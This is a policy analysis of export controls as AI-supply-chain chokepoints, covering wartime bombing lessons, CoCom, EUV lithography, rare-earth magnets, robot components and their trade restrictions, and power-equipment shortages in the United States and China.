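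Liu and Yang use a database of 19 million diplomatic events to show that two countries negotiate more when their dependence on each other becomes more unequal. Dependence on imports matters more than dependence on export markets, which suggests that refusing to sell is usually a stronger threat than refusing to buy. They also find that countries build up trade power when relations sour. A government planning an export control should therefore expect its rival to look for chokepoints of its own.

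### Ball bearings, oil and gas

In the summer of 1943, American and British planners thought ball bearings were the perfect bottleneck in German war production. Nearly every German weapon with moving parts needed them, and about half of Germany's output came from around one town, Schweinfurt. According to Correll, the planners believed that destroying the industry could disrupt war production and perhaps shorten the war.

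The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry reprinted in Air University's *Strategic Bombing Surveys*, found that after bombers hit the Schweinfurt plants in August, September output was 35% of its level before the raid. Yet it found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

Germany had large stocks of bearings, and its engineers redesigned equipment to use other types. Most of the machine tools had survived under the collapsed roofs, and a new official with unlimited priority for labour and materials dispersed the industry. After losing 62 bombers in the October raid, more than a quarter of those they sent, the attackers did not return to Schweinfurt for four months. The delay gave Germany time, and output had recovered completely by the autumn of 1944. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* adds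 that the German economy had far more slack than anyone in the Allied command had realised.

The planners knew that Germany could not fight without bearings, but they misjudged how many it could do without for a year. You can't tell from an engineer's list of essential parts, or from a list of the inputs AI needs, how much of each item can be lost before the shortage matters.

Oil turned out differently. Germany was short of fuel throughout the war, and almost all its aviation petrol came from a small number of synthetic plants, which were too large and complex to disperse easily. Their combined output fell from 316,000 tons a month before the attacks began in May 1944 to 17,000 tons in September. Germany put as many as 350,000 men to work on repairs and new sites. The repair crews worked very quickly, but the bombers kept coming back, and Leuna, the biggest plant, averaged 9% of capacity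 over 22 attacks. Germany used up its fuel stocks in about six months, and in early 1945 the Soviet army overran 1,200 German tanks that had no petrol.

An embargoed buyer can respond in much the same ways as the German bearing industry did under Allied bombing: draw on stocks, redesign products, use idle capacity and launch a crash programme. The comparison is loose, because bombing destroys factories while an export control only withholds a sale. The bombing campaign against German oil worked because Germany had little slack and the Allies kept attacking.

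In 2022 Russia imposed another cut-off, reducing and then stopping gas deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany. Some German industrial leaders had warned of economic collapse, but that spring a group of economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann predicted substantial but manageable costs, because households and firms would adapt. The outcome was much closer to the economists' forecast. Germany bought more gas from other countries, factories and homes used less because prices were high, and the country had a mild recession. *The Power of Substitution*, a 2023 retrospective by Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann, reviews the episode.

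Russia had supplied roughly half of Germany's gas, an alarming share for the buyer but far below 95%. Gas is also the same product whoever sells it, so once Germany had arranged new deliveries, Norwegian gas worked as well as Russian gas. Advanced chipmaking machines are at the other extreme.

### CoCom and the problem of allies

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan tried to keep advanced military technology from the Soviet bloc. They agreed on lists of banned goods in an informal body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, uses CoCom's history to argue that the current controls on China will weaken over time.

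In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarine propellers had become much quieter. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, in breach of CoCom's export rules. The machines were more useful to the Soviet Union than many finished propellers would have been, because it could keep using them to make more. American officials had drawn a similar lesson in the 1970s, when they began to put more weight on controlling manufacturing know-how than finished products.

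That shift made the list longer and harder to defend, since the knowledge used to build a civilian computer also helps to build a military one. Allies resented the lost trade, and Washington's attempts to enforce its rules on foreign companies caused political crises within its alliances.

Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that the embargo's controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was not a neutral judge, and the CIA soon reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet technology imports, concludes more cautiously that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint. The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because the Soviet economy was also bad at using the technology it did obtain. China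 is much better at using what it obtains, so a leak today would probably help it more.

It seems reasonable to expect a leaky embargo run by reluctant allies to delay its target by a few years. In the Cold War, a delay of two to five years was useful but not decisive. The same delay may matter more in AI, where models improve much faster.

### The benchmark: extreme ultraviolet lithography

The AI supply chain has a far narrower chokepoint than any that CoCom policed. Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer circuits. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, then steers it with extremely precise mirrors. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), each machine costs $150 million to $400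 million and contains more than 100,000 parts. The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine on the market, and the Netherlands has banned their export to China since 2019.

**Is it binding?** China's AI companies are short of compute. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), says DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gap with the United States was mainly in compute. EUV lithography directly affects that shortage. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* calls it the only technology that can economically mass-produce complex chips from the 5-nanometre generation onwards.

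China can partly replace extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, but production is slower and more expensive. The DUV machines print with 193-nanometre light through a layer of water, and chipmakers can get finer features from them by exposing the same layer of the chip two, three or four times. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was selling 7-nanometre chips made this way in 2022. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC. It also estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, and that as few as 20% of the chips work.

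ASML also supplies 90% of immersion machines, but until recently it sold them to China freely. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of those sales in 2024, buying about 90 machines of the type that can make advanced chips. The EUV ban has therefore pushed China towards a worse tool from the same supplier, which the American Enterprise Institute calls a critical gap in the controls.

The gap could let through a lot of chips. Goujon and colleagues calculate that in 2027 China could make enough processor dies for about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips under pessimistic assumptions and more than 6 million under aggressive ones. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more powerful Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and its output is growing quickly. Finished Ascends also need high-bandwidth memory, which US rules ban from sale to China. Two South Korean companies and one American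 company supply the global market. The Chinese memory maker CXMT planned to mass-produce its own version in 2026 but had not yet proved that it could.

China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. A laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025 that could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips by that December, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), which drew on Reuters reporting. OC3D's *China sidesteps US ban with EUV chipmaking breakthrough* reports that the target for working chips is 2028. Even if engineers meet it, China will still be a long way from having a fleet of reliable machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that China's main established lithography company has only about 4% of the world market for one of the simplest kinds of machine. Huawei is also pursuing a way around the ban. Fortune's *Huawei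 touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) describes its patents for quadruple patterning, the most demanding form of repeated exposure, and casts doubt on whether this can reach the cutting edge.

**Can governments enforce the ban?** An EUV machine is about as easy to police as a high-technology product can be. Only one company makes it, few factories in the world can use it, and it is too large to smuggle in luggage. Lithography machines also need specialised maintenance. Immersion machines need it roughly every six months, and ASML often does the work on site in China. By stopping this servicing, a government can degrade machines it has already allowed to be exported, which it cannot do with chips.

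The rules on older machines have been much weaker. They often depend on who the buyer is or what the buyer says the machine is for. The Netherlands did not extend its controls to more of these machines until September 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute says the delay gave Chinese firms about two years to stockpile equipment. Like the German stocks of bearings, those purchases now reduce the effect of any stricter rule.

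An input is more worth controlling if the control does little harm to the countries imposing it. The EUV ban costs ASML less than a ban on its older machines would, because ASML had no established EUV business in China to lose. Its total sales to China were nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue, and the older machines were a large part of that. The harm grows when governments extend controls from machines that were never sold to China to machines that Chinese factories already own. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would put pressure on the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing and supplying parts for controlled equipment in those factories. Goujon and colleagues warn that China could respond by restricting tungsten, molybdenum or the magnets used in chipmaking machines.

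EUV tools pass all five tests more clearly than AI chips do. Chips are small enough to smuggle, companies can rent them remotely, and Chinese firms already make inferior ones. But a chip ban reduces a rival's compute immediately, while a tool ban takes years because it works by limiting the chips the rival can make. The two controls also support each other, because a chip ban is easier to get around if China can make good substitutes, and a tool ban matters little if China can import all the chips it wants.

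Both controls require only that chips be scarcer in China than the inputs they work with, not that chips be the only scarce input in an AI economy. There is strong evidence that chips are scarcer there than electricity. Goujon and colleagues project that by 2030 China will have enough power for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than double the figure for the United States. Huawei's system needs about 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing, which reduces China's total to the equivalent of roughly 110 gigawatts, but they still expect that to be enough to match American compute. In terms of power, China therefore resembles the chip-poor country in the previous section, which suffers most from a cut in chips.

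### Who holds the other inputs

Goujon and colleagues scored the United States, its partners and China on eight layers of the AI economy, mostly by converting market shares to a scale from 0 to 4. Their "G7+" adds the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel to the G7. Five of the layers relate most directly to physical inputs.

| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | China |
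|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Connected devices, including robots | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

On its own, the United States scores barely higher than China in semiconductors. Its partners hold most of the combined lead over China, including the Dutch lithography monopoly, Taiwanese chip manufacturing and South Korean memory. The strongest US export controls therefore depend on other governments, as CoCom did, though on fewer of them. The United States leads in cloud infrastructure by itself, but that lead depends on chips. China could build far more data centres if it had enough chips.

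A country can score high on an input without being able to deny it to others. China leads in energy, but it cannot use that lead to cut power to American data centres, because its power stations serve its own grid. Transformers and turbines need separate treatment because countries do trade them. The scores are also averages of market shares, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a buyer could switch suppliers. A mineral with tiny sales can matter more than a large industry. China produces about 79% of the world's germanium, a minor by-product of zinc used in data centres' fibre-optic cables, and restricted exports of it in 2023 after American chip controls.

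Raw materials are China's nearest equivalent to EUV. China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, and it refines nearly all the dysprosium and terbium that most high-performance magnets contain. New rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years to develop on average. In October 2025 Beijing announced that it would require licences for magnets and derivative products made anywhere in the world if they contained as little as 0.1% dysprosium and terbium from China. It then postponed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. Goujon and colleagues doubt that China could enforce the rule everywhere, but think that threatening selected companies with it might be enough.

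The steepness of the price table also favours the United States here. When China's share is close to 100%, even a modest supply from elsewhere would take away much of its leverage. Until that supply exists, every new American control on chipmaking tools risks a shortage of magnets.

Connected devices such as robots are hard to control because China can buy many of them from its own companies. In 2024, for the first time, Chinese suppliers provided most of the industrial robots installed in China, and Chinese companies make up an estimated 63% of the supply chain for humanoid robots. If robots became the bottleneck for AI labour in China, a Western ban on selling them would leave Chinese factories with the suppliers that most of them already use.

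## Robots and their components

An AI model can plan how to rewire an old school, including the order in which to pull the cables, but for now an electrician nearly always has to do the physical work. A capable robot could do that work instead. The model would also make the robot more valuable, because a robot that only repeats programmed movements is of little use in an unfamiliar building.

A shortage of robots is unlikely to appear first in China, which makes and installs more robots than any other country. Two restrictions from 2026 reflect that lead, though only the second is an export control. In July the United States barred new foreign-made mobile robots from its market, and in November China announced that some of the robots it makes would need export licences.

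### Inside a robot

A motor small enough to fit in a robot's knee spins quickly but with little force. A precision reducer, a compact set of gears, slows the rotation and multiplies the force. An encoder measures the joint's position, and a drive circuit regulates the current. A humanoid has dozens of these packages, which engineers call actuators or, when they come as single units, integrated joints.

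Actuators typically make up 40–60% of a humanoid robot's hardware cost, according to an August report by the research firm Gavekal Technologies, cited in a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished. Gavekal also says that China supplies most of the batteries, motor controllers and lidar (laser rangefinders) used in robots. The table shows roughly who supplies the other components.

| Part | What it does | Main suppliers |
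|---|---|---|
| Actuators and joints | Move the limbs | China, at by far the lowest prices |
| Precision reducers | Turn fast rotation into strong, accurate movement | Japan at the top end, with Chinese makers catching up |
| Magnets | Drive the motors | China |
| Sensors | Measure distance, position and touch | China for lidar, Japan for many camera sensors |
| Batteries and motor controllers | Supply and regulate power | China |
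| Onboard chips | Run the robot's software | American designs, chiefly Nvidia's, from factories in Taiwan and South Korea |
| AI models | Decide what the robot does | The United States leads in many areas |

The last row is based on the Associated Press article *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026), which contrasts the American lead in robot "brains" with China's ability to build robot bodies quickly and cheaply.

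Modern Robotics' *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) cites estimates that Ars Technica attributed to Morgan Stanley, in which a humanoid's actuators cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and about $58,000 on average from elsewhere. If actuators are 40–60% of the hardware cost, switching to non-Chinese ones makes the whole robot 65–98% more expensive. That is a large increase, but a much smaller obstacle than the headline of The Business Times' *Why it’s nearly impossible to build a robot without China* (2026) suggests. The estimate may understate the cost of avoiding Chinese parts, because actuators made elsewhere can still contain Chinese magnets, and their price would rise if every buyer wanted them at once.

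### How many robots each country makes

Manufacturers shipped around 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. The Chinese companies Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000, while American rivals such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer. These figures come from the research group Omdia, as cited in *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026), which puts China's share of the market at roughly 85%. China's industry ministry expects the country to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, according to *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026). That would be about eight times what its companies shipped in 2025.

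Fixed robot arms do far more of the world's work than humanoids, though humanoids get most of the attention. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 542,000 industrial robots newly installed worldwide in 2024. Chinese factories installed 295,000 of them, or 54%, and American factories about 34,000. The number of industrial robots operating in China passed two million that year.

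Many of those arms come from foreign brands, but their share is shrinking. According to the federation, Chinese suppliers held around 28% of their home market for most of the previous decade, 47% in 2023 and 57% in 2024.

The Chinese companies that make walking robots have surprisingly low-tech factories. *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever* (Chen, 2026) describes one or two automated lines in the building where actuators are made, on a floor otherwise full of people operating old winding machines. Unitree's prospectus calls its assembly "currently mainly manual". The company made almost 32,000 robots of all kinds in 2025 using machinery with a book value of about $1.7 million, or roughly $50 per robot.

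Chen concludes that the West will build the robots that make robots. One factory tour is weak evidence for that, especially as China already installs more factory robots than the rest of the world combined. A company with so little machinery has few machines that foreign governments could withhold through export controls, and any advantage it has over Western rivals probably comes from cheap assembly workers and nearby suppliers. Some of those suppliers must own more expensive equipment, such as machines for cutting gears.

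### The American ban on new foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises devices that transmit radio signals, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Products on that list can't receive the authorisation required to import, market or sell them in the United States. The law firm Sidley's briefing, *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, gives the details.

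The ban applies to machines that move along the ground at a distance from their operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock. They must also have a sensor, a data link of at least 200 kilobits a second and control software. Humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse robots, delivery robots and heavier household robots all meet that definition. The exclusions include medical robots, cars, drones (which have their own entry on the list) and fixed industrial arms, which do most of the work done by robots in American factories.

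A robot counts as foreign-produced unless its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. No individual part is on the list, so a company may still import Chinese actuators. But a robot whose actuators are all foreign is very unlikely to meet the threshold, because its domestic share would be at most 60% on Gavekal's figures.

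The cost test can also leave a robot further from qualifying when its maker moves its supply chain from a rival to an ally. A robot with $22,000 of Chinese actuators and $22,000 of American parts is 50% domestic. If its maker switches to Japanese or German actuators at $58,000, the domestic share falls to 28%.

Companies have two ways around the ban. They can keep selling models that the FCC authorised before 28 July, and the agency has let them issue protective software updates for those models until at least the start of 2029. Or they can ask the Pentagon for conditional approval by 1 January 2028. An applicant has to disclose its ownership and suppliers and commit to hiring, factory space and investment in the United States.

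It isn't clear whether Chinese companies have a realistic chance of approval. *FCC's ban on imports of Chinese advanced robots, power inverters* (Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the FCC is expected to exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. That would match how the FCC has treated internet routers, which it added to the list in March. A person familiar with the router decisions told Nikkei Asia that few exemptions had gone to products made in China.

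#### Power inverters

The same decision barred new foreign-produced power inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current or the reverse. Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, so they need inverters to feed a grid. The entry covers bidirectional devices with a wireless or similar connection for remote control or monitoring, according to Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's blog. Manufacturers of these devices can seek approval from either the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security.

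Connected inverters are a plausible target for sabotage, because someone who could switch off thousands at once could destabilise a grid. But the ban also leaves America with fewer suppliers when it wants to connect data centres quickly. Cheng Wang, an analyst at Morningstar, expects limited pressure on the American market because companies can still sell models that are already authorised. Those models will help less as they go out of date.

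#### What the ban is for

FCC chair Brendan Carr said the aim was to "secure America's critical supply chains". The determination behind the robot ban also cites a 2026 security flaw that exposed camera feeds and floor maps from thousands of household robots. Reuters' *Trump administration to ban new Chinese robots and inverters* (2026) adds that officials wanted to protect the AI buildout and bring production back to the United States.

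The ban restricts imports, so it does not restrict China's own supply of robots. Kangyuxiao Li, another Morningstar analyst, told Chan that the ban removes an important future market but "will not materially slow" China's development of humanoids, given its manufacturing base and other export markets. Chinese makers will lose some sales and therefore some economies of scale.

The ban hurts American buyers first. The Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, looked at 31 research papers led by American universities that used humanoids or robot dogs, and found that 28 used Unitree's machines. Startups also build products on cheap imported robots. In June, Nvidia unveiled a humanoid reference design that uses a Unitree chassis. Michael Perry of the Houston startup Persona AI told Nikkei Asia that suppliers of actuators, ball screws and batteries were already stretched before the ban.

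If other inputs really are America's bottleneck, the ban makes it worse. In the illustrative chip-rich country used earlier (C = 10, K = 1, sigma at 0.5), losing a tenth of its robots and other complements cuts output by 9%, while losing a tenth of its chips cuts it by 1%. Mobile robots are a tiny part of K today, so the ban will do far less damage than that in the near term. It would matter more in a future where robots do much of the physical work, and it makes that future more expensive for American companies to reach.

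Supporters could answer that the United States is paying more for robots now so that Beijing can't cut off the supply later, when the economy depends on them. This argument is reasonable if American production grows. Peter Cowhey, a former FCC official, doubts that it will. He told Nikkei Asia that the policy has no particular mechanism for replacing Chinese products with American ones. Evan Beard, who runs the American robot-arm maker Standard Bots, praised the ban and urged the FCC to extend it to fixed arms, which would benefit his company.

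#### Factory robots and Congress

The White House has also begun to consider restricting imports of fixed arms. Its proclamation of 28 October, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), follows an investigation under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The administration chose 180 days of trade talks instead of immediate tariffs. Stan (2026), in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*, reports that tariffs could follow and that the United States relies on imports for most of its factory robots.

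Many of those imports come from allies. The Japanese companies FANUC and Yaskawa have announced investments in American production, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026). The article also quotes Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the component maker Novanta, who is most worried about the shortage of American sensors, actuators and precision gears. A tariff on imports of those parts would make robots more expensive to build in the United States.

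The GUARD Act, which the House passed in July as part of its annual defence bill, would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots produced by foreign adversaries, including China. It would not affect private buyers, and Cleary Trade Watch thinks it may add little to existing procurement limits.

### China's licences for legged robots

On 30 November China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the customs agency published Announcement No. 63. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence for any legged robot that meets at least one of the thresholds below. The movement thresholds are higher for wheel-legged robots, which have wheels at the ends of their legs.

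| Characteristic | Legged | Wheel-legged |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Stable operation | At 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | Same |
| Communications | Radio or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Jump length | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
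| Climbing height | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

Two-legged and one-legged machines are exempt unless they can join together into a controlled robot. So a heavy robot dog needs a licence, but a finished humanoid generally doesn't, even if it weighs more than 80 kg.

The announcement also covers integrated joints, but only those specially designed for the controlled robots. To be covered, a joint must have a maximum torque above 200 newton-metres and deliver more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight. A 20 kg weight hanging at the end of a one-metre bar produces about 200 newton-metres.

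The joint controls don't cover a joint specially designed for Tesla's Optimus humanoid, however strong it is, because Optimus walks on two legs. This makes the text less alarming than Ars Technica's description of it. According to Modern Robotics, Ars Technica called the controls the biggest warning sign for American companies, partly because Tesla is trying to build Optimus with many Chinese components. Beijing could extend the controls to such joints in a later announcement, and a company planning a factory would be wise to consider that.

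The rules on software and know-how are much broader because they cover all types of legged robot, including humanoids. Exporters will need licences for specially designed operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to the cloud, and systems for collecting data and training models. The list of controlled know-how has ten entries, including dexterous hands, flexible joints, navigation and the coordination of robot swarms. It exempts motion control for basic research. The announcement doesn't specify how customs should treat software already installed on an exempt humanoid.

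Even robots exempt from export controls may face delays. According to *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026), exporters must declare the specifications of any robot close to the control thresholds, and customs officials can hold a shipment if they doubt the declaration.

#### Non-proliferation or retaliation?

Beijing justifies the controls on military grounds. In Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that the items can be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that licensing them fulfils China's non-proliferation obligations. The spokesperson also said that China would approve applications that meet the requirements and had notified the countries with which it holds export control talks. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, also told the Associated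 Press that the aim was to keep sensitive technology from foreign militaries.

Ars Technica wrote that the move "may be a response" to three US measures: the July ban, the October proclamation and the November limits on remote access to chips. Nobody has quoted the Chinese government as saying so.

The hardware thresholds support the official explanation, because load-carrying robot dogs that work in a desert or an Arctic winter have obvious military uses. That explanation fits the controls on software and know-how less well. A system for training a humanoid to fold laundry has little to do with bomb disposal, and a government that wanted to keep an industrial lead would control much the same things. The timing is also consistent with retaliation. Most likely the rules serve both security and industrial aims, and Beijing gains the option of slowing licences when relations worsen.

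### What China could withhold

China would gain little leverage over the United States by restricting exports of finished humanoids, because Washington's July ban already keeps new Chinese models out. The same is true of factory robot arms, which American buyers can get from Japan.

Parts are more promising because the American ban doesn't cover them. On the five tests for a controllable input, actuators do reasonably well on supply but much worse on replacement. Morgan Stanley's figures suggest that buyers can find alternatives at 2.6 times the price, which would strain a startup but which a defence contractor could afford. Other countries can also build more actuator factories. Chen saw people wrapping copper wire round motor cores by hand, and companies elsewhere could pay higher wages for the same work or automate it.

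A magnet shortage is a more serious threat because new rare-earth mines take so long to develop. It would also disrupt actuator production in every other country, so China can limit robot production abroad more effectively by restricting exports of magnets than of robots.

Enforcement would be uneven. Customs officers can check a robot dog's weight, but code is easy to copy, and buyers anywhere can take apart an exempt humanoid to study its joints. Chinese companies would also lose foreign customers to rivals. Unitree's shares fell as much as 9.2% the day after the announcement, although the wider market was also falling.

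If China cut off supplies today, American output would barely fall, because so little of it depends on walking robots. The threat grows with the number of robots in use. It would be greatest if the United States had plenty of AI labour, relied on robots for its physical work, and still bought the magnets for them from China.

### What the United States and its allies could withhold

Foreign companies supplied 43% of the industrial robots installed in China in 2024, or about 127,000 machines, according to the federation. If they stopped selling there for a year, China's stock of robots would be roughly 6% smaller than it would otherwise have been, even if Chinese suppliers made no extra robots. In the illustrative chip-poor country (C = 1, K = 10), a 6% fall in all complements cuts output by about half a percent. Foreign robot makers would lose a market nearly four times the size of the American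 one.

Japanese reducers look like a better target, because many robot brands depend on a few suppliers. Nabtesco has long said it holds about 60% of the world market for the heavy-duty reducers in medium and large factory robots, and Harmonic Drive Systems is the leading maker of lighter ones. A reducer has to move smoothly through millions of cycles with almost no play between its gears, which takes good steel, precise grinding and years of practice. If Japan stopped selling reducers to China, Chinese makers of heavy or very accurate robot arms would probably struggle for a few years.

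Japanese reducer makers are still far from having a monopoly like ASML's. Chinese companies such as Leaderdrive already make reducers and have won a sizeable share of their home market. Unitree's robots use simpler planetary gearboxes, which China makes in large numbers, so a ban would have little effect on the walking robots that worry US policymakers. It is hard to say exactly how fast China is replacing the Japanese parts. Chinese brands' share of the home market for finished robots rose ten percentage points in 2024, but that overstates the pace because a Chinese robot arm can contain a Japanese reducer.

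**Machine tools**, such as the grinders and milling machines that shape gears and screws, are one step further back in the supply chain. CoCom's trouble over the Toshiba milling machines is a reason to control them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, already lists the most accurate ones. Japan, Germany and Switzerland make many of the best, so a coalition to restrict them would be possible. But China has a very large machine tool industry, and the foreign machines already in its factories will run for decades. A ban would limit the quality of new capacity long before it reduced the number of robots. The electronic controllers for high-end tools, where FANUC and Germany's Siemens are strong, may be a narrower target.

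**Onboard chips** are the component in which American companies have the clearest lead. Unitree has sold research versions of its robots with Nvidia's Jetson computers inside. Withholding such chips would be a nuisance, since a less efficient Chinese processor gives off more heat and drains the battery sooner, but it would not stop production. If each needs one main processor, 100,000 humanoids would require only about 8% as many chips as the 1.2 million Ascends that Goujon and colleagues think China could make dies for in 2027 under pessimistic assumptions. A robot's chip can also be smaller and simpler than an Ascend, so Beijing could give robot makers priority and lose little data-centre capacity.

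Data-centre chips may limit robots more than onboard chips do. Companies need them to train the models that control robots, and could also use them to run those models remotely. Bara estimates that dexterous handling takes between 10^15 operations a second, about what one H100 can do, and a thousand times that. So 100,000 humanoids would need the equivalent of between 100,000 H100s, which China could manage, and 100 million, which is far beyond its supply. That range is too wide for a forecast, and today's humanoids use only a single onboard computer for simple tasks. But if the true figure is near the top, the existing chip controls will restrict Chinese robots more than a ban on gears could.

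The strongest case for adding robot parts to the export controls is military. *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* describes footage of a robot from the state-backed arms maker Norinco that appears to crawl under barbed wire and drop a mock charge. For a government that wants to keep its best actuators and sensors out of such machines, controls only need to make the Chinese army's robots somewhat worse, even if China's economy doesn't suffer.

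Robot controls could also be a backstop if chip controls fail. If China's chips became as plentiful as its robots (C = 10, K = 10 in the same formula), halving its complements would cut output by a third, compared with 8% when chips are scarce. An embargo on reducers or machine tools would then be worth much more than it is now. But waiting would weaken the embargo, because Chinese suppliers are improving every year, and openly preparing it would give them a reason to improve faster.

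Acting now would also do harm, mostly to Japan. Its companies would lose Chinese customers, and Beijing could retaliate by withholding the magnets that Japanese motors need. Tokyo might accept this if the control did serious damage to China. But a ban on robot parts would close a large market to Japanese companies, and China makes most of these parts itself.

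## Power equipment and electricity supply

An electricity shortage stops AI models from running, whereas a robot shortage only leaves them with less to do. American companies often have chips before they have the power to run them. Chinese companies can get power for a data centre quickly but then struggle to buy good chips.

Chinese state media argue that cheap electricity can offset the chip controls. The US government has begun to restrict imports of transformers and turbines, but not exports.

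### From the power plant to the chip

The generator in a gas power plant produces electricity at roughly 13,000 to 19,000 volts. A transformer, essentially coils of copper wire around a steel core, raises the voltage for transmission, because high-voltage lines lose less energy. Near the data centre, more transformers lower it again, usually to 480 volts inside an American data hall. Switchgear, the breakers and switches along the way, cuts off a faulty circuit before it damages the others. If the grid fails, the batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) power the data centre until diesel generators start. Finally, each server's power supply converts the alternating current into the low-voltage direct current that chips use.

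*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The data centre needs equipment for a peak load of about 131 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which covers memory, networking, cooling and a safety margin as well as the chips. Cooling takes little energy in a cold climate and much more in a hot, humid one. During training, a server's power use can jump by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and this happens on all the servers at once, so operators may also need equipment to smooth the load.

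### Where American projects wait longest

New gas turbines and grid connections now take the longest to obtain. The table's figures for transformers and buildings come from *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), which cites a 2025 industry survey for transformers. The other figures come from Newkirk and colleagues. Their grid figures measure how long new power plants wait for a connection, which is only a rough guide to how long a data centre waits.

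| Item | Typical wait in the United States |
|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | 4–7 years |
| Grid connection | 2.5–5 years, depending on the state |
| Transformer linking a power plant to the grid | 144 weeks |
| Other large power transformers | 128 weeks |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | Often several years |
| Data centre building | About 2 years |
| Off-grid solar panels with batteries | About 2 years |

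The queue for turbines is still growing. Orders and reservations at GE Vernova, the main American manufacturer, rose from 62 to 83 gigawatts (GW) in the last quarter of 2025. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that they reached 116 GW by the middle of 2026, when the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. The company expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year, at an average price per kilowatt almost 50% higher than in 2025 (ServerNews, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, 2026). Only about a fifth of its gas customers are data centre operators. Some buyers now order very early. Chevron ordered seven large turbines roughly two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from them.

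Transformers are also scarce, though people disagree about how scarce. Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* estimates that the American market will be about 15% short of power transformers in 2026. Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, expect copper to start limiting supply in 2027. If electricity demand grows quickly, they project a 2030 shortage of more than a quarter across transformers, converters, UPS systems and similar equipment. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that the gap for transformers alone is almost 15% in that case and disappears if demand grows modestly. These percentages are rough because manufacturers rarely publish their capacity, so Yao and Dvorkin infer factory output from supplies of raw materials.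 Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* quotes brokers who deny that there is a real shortage and blame buyers for looking in too few places.

Leaving chips idle costs far more than the electricity to run them. Newkirk and colleagues value an hour of H100 time at $2.40, the chip's rental price. At that rate, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a year costs about $2.1 billion. A year's electricity for a data centre housing those chips costs about $100 million at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, even if it always runs at its full 131 megawatts.

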